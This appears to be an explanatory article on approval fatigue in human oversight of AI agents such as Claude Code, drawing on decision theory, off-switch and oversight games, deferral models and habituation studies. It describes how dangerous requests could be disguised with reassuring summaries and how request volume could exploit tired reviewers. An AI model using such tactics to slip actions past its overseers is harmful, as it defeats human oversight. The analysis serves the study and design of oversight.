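# Approval Fatigue: How Repeated Requests Affect the Care of Human Overseers

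## What an approval can tell us, and why a high approval rate does not settle it

Approval fatigue is a decline in the care that people give to approval requests, caused by the number or repetition of those requests. An approval request pauses an action until a person, the overseer, allows or refuses it. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on its user's computer, has been a common source of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the program's original default, which was to ask the user before running a command or modifying a file. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has by default decided whether to allow these actions in new sessions on several subscription plans, though users can still switch to a mode that asks them. In that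 mode, the prompt may show a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which starts a script in the user's project, and the script does not run until the user approves it. Hospital ordering software works similarly when it warns a doctor that two drugs may interact. If the doctor goes ahead despite the warning, that is called an override, and it is the hospital counterpart of an approval.

Approving such a request authorises an action that the program had no permission to take on its own, and gives the organisation someone to answer for the result. The approval is also supposed to show that a person looked at the action and judged it safe. If the user rubber-stamps the request, meaning they approve it without checking, they have still given permission, and an employer can still ask them what went wrong. But the approval is no longer evidence of safety, because it doesn't depend on whether the action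 is safe. Approval fatigue raises the question of how much an approval still reveals about safety when the overseer has to give hundreds of them.

How carefully people review requests matters a good deal for AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions themselves. Among the protections that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues, approval at the moment of action is the only kind that stops the agent and leaves the decision to a human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, answering a US government consultation, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking about each action. A low refusal rate is much weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks, though people who make this case often cite it.

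### The likelihood ratio of an approval

Call a request dangerous if it is one that the overseer is there to stop. The base rate is the share of requests that are in fact dangerous, and it depends on what arrives, whoever is reviewing. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the overseer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the overseer refuses. The last two together fix how much an approval is worth as evidence, through a quantity that statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

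P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe) = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false refusal rate)

The numerator is the chance that the overseer approves a dangerous request, and the denominator is the chance that the same overseer approves a safe one. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the approval carries no information. A ratio near 0 means that dangerous requests are hardly ever approved. The ratio can exceed 1 if someone disguises dangerous requests so that they look more routine than requests that really are routine. Google DeepMind, in work on traps for agents described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, anticipates attacks of this kind, which present the human reviewer with harmless-looking summaries.

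By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved action is dangerous equal the odds before anyone reviewed it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are dangerous. A careful reviewer catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 2% of the 990 safe ones, about 20. Another reviewer reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
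|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests let through, of 10 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Safe requests let through, of 990 | 970 | 960 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Danger among approved requests | 0.1% | 1% |
| Danger among refused requests | 31% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 0.10 | 1 |

Before review, the odds that a request was dangerous were 1 to 99. The careful reviewer's approval lowers them to about 1 to 970, while the random reviewer's approval leaves them unchanged. Someone who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two reviewers apart, because both approve about 97% of requests. That rate is realistic. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and adds that most of the prompts are likely for safe, routine commands.

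The overall refusal rate is the share of dangerous requests times the catch rate, plus the share of safe requests times the false refusal rate. If only 1% of requests are dangerous, an overseer who catches all of them will have an approval rate just one percentage point lower than an overseer who catches none, given the same false refusal rate. Almost all other variation in the approval rate comes from how often overseers refuse safe requests.

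A rise in the approval rate over time is just as hard to interpret, because it can look almost the same whether the reviewer has become worse or better. If the careful reviewer stops catching any harmful requests but still refuses 2% of safe ones, the approval rate rises from 97.1% to 98.0%. If the reviewer instead keeps the old catch rate but gets better at recognising safe requests, so that false refusals fall to 1%, it rises to 98.1%.

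An approval rate still limits how many dangerous requests an overseer could have caught, because an overseer cannot catch more than he or she refuses in total. If 10% of requests were dangerous, someone who approved 97% of all requests would have caught at most three in ten of the dangerous ones. If the approval rate is exactly 100%, either nothing dangerous arrived or the overseer missed all of it. But to use either inference, we need to know what share of requests were dangerous, and in most real settings nobody does.

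Refusals are more revealing than approvals and take less work to audit. In the example, an auditor who checked the 29 or so requests that the careful reviewer refused would find 9 dangerous ones, while the random reviewer's 30 refusals would typically contain none. This audit can't measure the catch rate, because the dangerous requests a reviewer missed are among the 970 or so approvals. Measuring it directly requires requests whose status the tester already knows. For example, the tester can plant dangerous requests that would have no real effect if approved, and see whether the overseer refuses them.

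### The surveillance court and the insurer

Two institutions with large published records show how the inference goes wrong. One is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may conduct wiretaps or searches to gather foreign intelligence. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp, and one way of counting its decisions seems to support them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government filed 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight.

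A final application comes late in the process, however. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a decision. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) explained in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy that one judge is on duty each week and handles most of the work with the help of staff attorneys. The government can then rewrite a proposal that has raised doubts, or drop it. According to figures from the courts' administration, reported by the U.S. Department of Justice, the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical search in 2025. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. So 61% of proposals went through unchanged, while the approval rate for final applications that year was 100%.

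The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the yearly counts, counts a change to a proposed order only if it is substantive, such as a shorter duration, a new reporting requirement or a different description of the target. It also counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it after hearing that the court would not grant it. Earlier figures are of similar size. In another letter, from October 2013, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months. Judge James Boasberg, who used to sit on the court, gave a figure of about 20% in remarks that Law360 reported.

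Judges who refuse applications at the draft stage will approve nearly everything that reaches the final stage, so a high approval rate does not show that they approve carelessly. This earlier screening may make the final approvals informative, but it does not prove that they are. Nobody has published an independent judgement of which applications deserved refusal, so we do not know what share did or how many of those the judges caught. A judge can also shorten an order while missing that the facts behind it are wrong. For the same kinds of application, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 308 proposals in 2024, of which the court granted 228, or 74%, without modification. That share fell to 61% a year later, which could be because the judges were stricter or because the applications were weaker.

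At the American health insurer Cigna, the revealing figure was how long doctors spent on each approval. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a process known inside the company as PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness. If the two do not match, the software marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs. In this case the proposed action is a refusal to pay, the doctor's signature is the approval, and a dangerous request is one to refuse a claim that the company should have paid. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 such refusals, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at once took ten seconds.

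Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) then stated publicly in July that the process speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In its fuller account, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, that it takes place after treatment, and that 94% of the claims it handles are paid automatically. Cigna's medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and a physician whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code.

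The 94% measures how the software sorts claims, not what the doctors do with the rest. To judge that, we would need to know how often a doctor looked at a proposed refusal and declined to sign, and neither side has given that number. Without it, the 1.2 seconds is the best evidence available. A short glance can be enough when everything relevant is on the screen, but nobody opens and reads a medical file in that time. If the documents are right, the signature added almost nothing to what the code match had already established, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

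This does not mean that most of the refusals were wrong. With a good list of codes, most decisions would be correct even if doctors signed them unread. ProPublica did find a clear error, the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test that an independent reviewer later judged medically necessary. But appeals cannot show what share of wrongful refusals the doctors caught, because few patients appeal. One company document estimated that 5% would. The courts have not yet settled the matter. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that in 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* adds that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts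 because they could not disprove Cigna's assertion that it had not used PxDx on their claims. The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August 2026.

### Five causes of the same click

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping, but nothing in its account points to fatigue. The process left the patient's file out of every decision, including the first of the day, so even a rested doctor with a single claim to sign would have had no more information. A quick, unexamined approval can have at least five causes: habituation, tiredness, overload, a justified expectation that requests are safe, and prompts that the overseer cannot understand.

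Users of AI agents report all five of these causes in their own behavior. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Participants described their own habits, which the study did not check against logs, and people with strong feelings about permission prompts may have been more willing to take part. The study is therefore good evidence of which causes exist, but weak evidence of how common each one is.

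Habituation means responding less strongly to something because it has been repeated. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and stopped caring. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But people would report the same change if they had good reason to relax. A user who has seen a hundred harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and several interviewees gave other sensible grounds for being less careful. Some ran the agent in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Others had watched it perform reliably several times.

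Habituation and expectation call for different remedies. Habituation is a response to the prompt itself, so a prompt that looks different or appears less often should restore some care, even if requests are as safe as before. Expectation depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. If overseers rightly believe that 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a new design will not hold their attention, because they soon learn that the redesigned prompts are harmless too. The remedy is to change which requests reach them. A standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions, can remove the harmless classes altogether. Risk tiering, which sorts actions by possible harm so that only some reach the overseer, raises the base rate among those that remain.

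An approval is also not evidence of safety when a user approves every request because they rightly expect nearly all of them to be safe. Nearly everything they approve will be safe, but the likelihood ratio is still 1. The safety comes from the sandbox or the agent, and the click adds nothing to it. That may be acceptable, as long as nobody counts the click as a second safeguard.

Tiredness and overload are also easy to confuse. Tiredness is a loss of capacity after effort. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that reading each request and deciding by hand was exhausting. Overload is having more requests than the available time allows, and it can affect someone who has just started work. Another interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A third said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. *Don't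 Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and their users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without any prompts, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise face.

Breaks, shorter shifts and handing over to someone else help a tired overseer, but not an overloaded one, who returns to a longer queue. Reducing overload requires more overseers or a lower escalation rate, which is the share of proposed actions that go to a human instead of being decided automatically. Batching, which means putting several actions in one request or delivering requests at set times, is less certain to help. It reduces interruptions, but the overseer still has as much to read unless the grouped actions can be judged together.

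None of these measures works against prompts that nobody can understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts, which show a command but not its effect on the user's files, played a part in 31 of the 290 reports. Sometimes no description of the action would be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, since an action that is harmless alone can complete a forbidden sequence. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action and then saw the agent do something they had not expected. An overseer who cannot tell what an action will do judges the first request no better than the five-hundredth. Reducing the number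 of prompts does not make the remaining ones any clearer, so the remedy has to be a change in what they display, such as the files an action would touch or whether the user could undo it.

Of the five, habituation, tiredness and overload fit the definition of approval fatigue, provided that the requests themselves cause them. Tiredness might instead come from the rest of the job, and a shortage of time from a deadline. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work planned not to read anything, which reflects the deadline more than the prompts. Opaque prompts are a separate fault that requires no repetition. Justified expectation is harder to classify. It also grows as people see more requests, but it does so because those requests are harmless. A test can separate it from fatigue by holding the number of requests fixed and varying how many are dangerous, or the other way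 round.

The survey also contains evidence against general inattention. Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) believed that they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Only 20.6% reported approving by default. People probably overstate their care in such answers. But if the pattern is even roughly right, many users informally sort requests by risk, approving requests to read a file with little thought and checking requests to delete one. These users would approve a very high share of all requests, but could still catch a high share of destructive commands.

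Mistaking one cause of approval for another matters most where software learns from the answers. Some proposed permission systems use a user's past approvals to predict what they would allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that did so would give the agent more freedom based on requests the user had approved without looking.

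## Models of an overseer with limited attention

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, asking before acting cannot leave the asker worse off on average, because the asker can ignore a useless answer. Approval requests do not meet those conditions, and the later models in this section work out the consequences.

### What free information is worth

Good considered someone who has to choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. This person ranks acts by expected utility, the value of an act's possible results weighted by how probable they are. They can choose at once, or they can make an observation, revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose afterwards. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the value of act j if the observation turns out as k, weighted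 by the probabilities. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The right-hand side is the value of choosing at once, with one act to cover every possible observation. The left-hand side is the value of waiting, which allows a different act for each observation. Waiting is never worse, because the person can still pick the act they would have chosen anyway, and it is strictly better if some observation would change their choice. Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage did so in a 1954 book. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

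For an approval request, the observation is the overseer's answer. In the earlier example, one action in 100 is dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous action takes four hours to repair and each safe one saves five minutes. A program that never asks gains 2.55 minutes per action on average. Asking the careful reviewer raises the average to 4.61 minutes, while asking the random one lowers it to 2.47. This is consistent with Good's result, because his decision-maker may ignore a worthless answer. An approval gate makes the answer binding, so random refusals reduce the average gain.

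Good himself limited the result to observations whose cost is negligible. According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, this means that looking must have no cost in time, money or lost opportunity. It must also not affect the events on which an act's success depends, and the decision-maker must expect to revise their beliefs and choose ideally afterwards. Repeated approval requests can violate all of these conditions. Each request takes up the overseer's time and delays the agent. A question about the first action may also make the overseer read the two-hundredth request less carefully, and an overseer who has stopped reading requests no longer revises their beliefs in response to them.

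Wheeler argues that supposed exceptions to Good's principle are cases where learning has a hidden downside. On this view, the harm that the first question does to the overseer's two-hundredth answer counts against asking the first question. Someone designing a single prompt will easily miss this harm, because each request adds only a little and the effect appears in the answers to other requests.

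Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking takes no effort but still does harm. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a viewer can only place the hand to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. The viewer therefore thinks "even" is more likely exactly when the position is odd, so a bet based on the glance always loses. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what the viewer learns. An overseer faces a similar danger when a harmful request carries a reassuring summary, because a quick look then makes them more confident that the request is safe.

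### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to a machine that can choose whether to let a human stop it. In their game a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know for certain. The robot's goal is to do what is best for that human. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait while the human allows it or presses the off switch. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

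Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this result restates the value-of-information theorem, with the human's decision as the observation.

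They then let the human err, with π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is always right, and as β grows the answer approaches a coin toss. For any β above 0, mistakes are most likely when little is at stake. If a robot believes an action has an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. The formula gives the following gains from waiting.

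| Error parameter β | Human allows the good action | Human allows the bad action | Gain from waiting, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | −0.01 |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | −0.20 |

At β = 2 the human still stops nearly three-quarters of the bad actions, but also refuses enough good ones to cancel the benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

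The robot's own uncertainty matters as well. If its belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π′ is the slope of π, or how strongly the human's answer responds to the value of the action. Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. Waiting is worth most when the robot is very unsure and the answers track the stakes closely. A robot with a confident estimate gains less and loses more from erratic reversals. Confidence cannot simply be designed away, since *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 follow-up, notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

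A fatigued overseer mostly approves requests, rather than deciding by coin toss as in this model. If the overseer approves every action (π(U) = 1), Δ is zero as long as the robot expects its action to do good on average. If the overseer judges a share q of requests perfectly and approves the rest unread, the gain in the example is 0.4 × q, which falls to zero as q does. Rubber-stamping therefore leaves the human no worse off than if the robot had acted alone, not counting the time that the requests take. If the robot expects its action to do harm on average, however, it should switch itself off, and asking an overseer who rubber-stamps requests makes the outcome worse because the action goes ahead.

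Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single decision and left repeated ones to later work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to "play" or "ask" while the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human trusts, the proposed action goes ahead unexamined. The human cannot override an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost of oversight, but applies it only when the agent asks and the human oversees. An unread approval therefore has no cost in that model, although a real prompt interrupts its user even if the user approves it without reading.

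### When a request is worth reading

The overseer faces a similar choice, between reading a request and approving it unread. Write b for the base rate, L for the average loss from a dangerous action, d for the catch rate of someone who reads, and c for the cost of reading. Approving unread costs b × L on average. Reading costs c and leaves an average loss of b × L × (1 − d), since the reader misses some dangerous actions. Reading is therefore worth the effort only if

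b × L × d > c

Suppose a dangerous action takes four hours to repair and a reader catches 90% of such actions. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, reading a request saves about 13 seconds on average, so a 20-second read takes longer than it saves. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, reading saves about 130 seconds. A 20-second read breaks even when about 1 in 650 requests is dangerous. If the reader also refuses 2% of safe requests and each refusal wastes a minute, this adds about 1.2 seconds per request, which raises the break-even rate slightly.

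The number of requests does not appear in this inequality. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an overseer has as much reason to skip reviewing a single request as to skip reviewing each of five hundred. An overseer who follows the inequality may therefore look fatigued when they are only responding reasonably to a low base rate.

A higher volume of requests can increase the delay that each review causes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, so each extra minute of checking delays those tasks. In that model, reviewers become more selective as attention gets scarcer, and check more drafts when errors do more harm or checking works better. If ten idle agents are waiting for an overseer, a 20-second read takes 20 seconds of the overseer's time and 200 seconds of agent time. A read that is worthwhile in a quiet hour may therefore not be worthwhile in a busy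 one, even if the overseer isn't tired.

Overseers can also read part of a request. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing planted errors in company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup therefore added 32 points, while later ones added eight or nine each on average. If a human's first glance caught a similar share of errors, it would save an average of four to five seconds in the four-hour example at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so a three-second glance would be worthwhile even though a full 20-second read would not.

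In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used the same inequality to defend people who ignore security advice. He argued that advice does more harm than good unless the effort it takes is less than the reduction in risk times the harm. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented it completely would save each user an average of just under one second a day, so following it would have to take less time than that. For phishing, where fake websites steal passwords, Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing. As far as Herley could determine, every warning users saw about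 a website's security certificate was a false alarm, so the base rate was about zero and reading the warnings took more time than it could save.

Herley made these estimates in 2009 to show that users were reasonable, not that warnings were useless. He wanted advisers to find out how often attacks succeed and to drop advice that no longer helps. He compared attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze, because everyone who issues a new instruction ignores the effort it demands of users. Approval prompts from several programs can compete for attention in the same way. Each prompt's designer gains an extra check, but the prompt leaves the overseer with less attention for the others.

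The main reply to Herley is that what is rational for the overseer may be bad for everyone else. Herley's own evidence includes an example, since American banks absorbed almost all the direct losses from online fraud and customers therefore had little to gain from preventing them. But Herley found that the advice about phishing was not worth following even when he counted losses regardless of who paid, because total US phishing losses were only about 33 cents per online adult per year.

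For AI agents the gap can be much wider. Suppose the person who approved the dangerous action loses four hours to it, and their colleagues and customers lose another 36. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reading a request saves the overseer 13 seconds on average and saves everyone together 130. Since reading takes 20 seconds, the overseer has no selfish reason to do it, but their employer has a good reason to want them to.

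Rare disasters cause a similar problem, even when the overseer bears the whole loss. If one dangerous action in a thousand causes a loss of 10,000 hours, the average loss rises from four hours to about 14. The same 20-second read then saves about 45 seconds on average at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. But an overseer who judges the stakes by experience has almost certainly never seen such a disaster, and will keep acting as if the average loss were four hours.

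### Which requests to send

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser who supplies information to a person making a decision. Processing the information takes effort, and the person may ignore any part of it. The adviser cares only about the quality of the decision. When the world can be in just two states, the adviser should always disclose everything. With three or more states, the adviser can improve some decisions by withholding information, because the person may otherwise focus on the less important parts.

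A single request that is either safe or dangerous is a two-state case, so under the model there is no reason to hide its details. But when a thousand requests compete for one person's attention, holding some back might improve the decisions, provided that the right ones still reach that person.

An example shows how much that proviso matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. The overseer can read 50 requests carefully, catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them, and approves the rest unread. If all 1,000 actions are submitted for approval and the overseer reads 50 at random, those 50 will include an average of 0.5 dangerous actions, and the overseer will catch an average of 0.45.

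A filter could score every action for risk and send the overseer only the 50 highest. If those include 8 of the 10 dangerous actions, the overseer catches 7.2, or 16 times as many for the same effort. The base rate among the requests the overseer sees rises from 1% to 16%. In the four-hour example, reading one of these requests saves about 35 minutes on average, so the overseer has a much stronger reason to read them.

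If the filter is no better than chance, the 50 requests it sends contain an average of 0.5 dangerous actions, and the overseer again catches 0.45. The overseer receives 950 fewer prompts but the system is no safer, so asking less helps only if the selection is good. A random cut could help somewhat if the overseer would have read each of the 50 less carefully in the larger pile, but even an overseer who read a random 50 perfectly would catch only 0.5 dangerous actions on average.

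The good filter still allows two dangerous actions without human review. If all 1,000 requests could wait, the overseer could start with the riskiest and catch the same 7.2 dangerous actions without a filter. But an agent usually proposes one action at a time mid-task, so the system must decide whether to send each one to the overseer before later ones arrive.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies this sequential problem. In each round, an AI system proposes a decision with a reliability score, and the method chooses whether to have the decision audited. It aims to keep the share of errors that escape below a set limit with as few audits as possible, even if the errors change in response to earlier audits. The model assumes that audits are perfect, unlike the 90% reader in the example, and that only an audit reveals whether a decision was wrong. A filter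 for approval requests has the same limitation, because its misses are among the actions that nobody reads. Sending the overseer a small random sample of the actions that the filter scores low would give some idea of how many it misses.

### Reviewers with a limit and reviewers who tire

"Learning to defer" methods train software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human. Much of the research on them assumes the human's accuracy and availability never change. Under that assumption, if one expert is better than the software and all other experts, the best policy is to send that person every case.

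Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, ruled this out by capping how many cases each person can take. The caps can change from day to day as staff come and go. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be wrong on a given case, then assigns all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors within those limits. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The analysts never tire, so the last case within someone's limit gets the same care as the first, as it does with the overseer who has 50 careful reads.

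*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a gradual decline. In its system, FALCON, a simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. Only cases sent to the expert add to the workload. The software bases its choice on both the workload and the case itself, so it can save a fresh expert for hard cases and stop relying on a tired one. The workload resets to zero at the start of each session to approximate overnight recovery.

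On one set of images, allowing for fatigue helped more as fatigue got worse. Zhang and colleagues trained each method on the fatigue pattern being tested, then averaged its accuracy over every possible division of work between human and software. When the experts stayed accurate throughout, FALCON scored 79.6 and the best alternative 78.8. With ordinary fatigue, the scores were 76.9 and 73.1. When the experts' accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, the scores were 72.4 and 67.4.

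All these experts were simulated. One test used a real curve from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which mammogram readers' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the researchers still generated the human answers from the curve. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that a tired expert picks at random among the wrong labels. A tired overseer of an AI agent would more likely err by approving.

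Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, brought these ideas to the approval of AI agents' actions, crediting FALCON for the tiring reviewer and DeCCaF for the treatment of costs and capacity. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests have already arrived:

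r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request. That chance then drops by two percentage points per request, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan wrote 125 actions for the test, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as bad enough to block. The simulation counts the last two groups as dangerous. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

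| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the guard's escalation rate increases, safety first rises because fewer dangerous actions go ahead automatically. It then falls because safe requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan calls this pattern an inverted U.

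This inverted U follows from the decline that Turan assumed, and nobody observed it in people. Turan says so and proposes a study of human reviewers to estimate the curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of AI-written code approved more with less scrutiny over time, but the simulation's slope and floor do not come from such data. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could exploit such a decline by raising the volume of requests.

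The best rates in the table would not carry over to ordinary use either. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, so a guard had to send well over half of all actions to the overseer to catch most of the danger. If 1% of actions were dangerous, a guard that sent the same share would send mostly safe requests.

It is also unclear which actions count as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among these personas was κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. These figures show how much a model's labels vary with the role it is given, and human reviewers might agree more or less. If people disagree as much, a catch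 rate will depend heavily on whose labels define a dangerous action.

The table below applies Turan's reliability formula to the earlier example of 10 dangerous actions among 1,000. It shows the average number of dangerous actions caught, assuming they are spread evenly through the requests the reviewer receives.

| Requests sent | 50 careful reads, the rest unread | Turan's curve, capacity 25 | The same curve without the 20% floor |
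|---|---|---|---|
| 50, including 8 dangerous actions | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 50 chosen at random | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The good filter does best under all three assumptions. On Turan's curve, sending everything is far better than sending a random 50, even though the reviewer is exhausted for more than 900 of the requests. An inverted U therefore requires both a reviewer who tires and a guard that is better than chance at choosing what to send. Sending everything does well on Turan's curve because the reviewer still stops one dangerous action in five, however many requests have come before. Without that minimum, a tired reviewer eventually approves everything, and most of the advantage of sending all 1,000 disappears.

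## Experiments on repeated warnings and rare dangers

Turan's simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action until it has seen a fixed number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional request. In studies of repeated computer warnings, people's attention began to fall the second time they saw a warning, but their refusals of risky requests fell much more slowly, over weeks. Other experiments found that people also miss dangers because the dangers are rare, even with unlimited time for each case.

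### Attention to a repeated warning

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings while scanning their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, studied 25 people in a scanner and another 80 at their own computers, using the second group's mouse movements as a proxy for attention. Both groups habituated less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown.

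A single session cannot show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements for *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, for three seconds each time, and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. The researchers also showed pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. A tired person would pay less attention to the new pictures too, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness by comparing attention to the new pictures with attention to the warnings.

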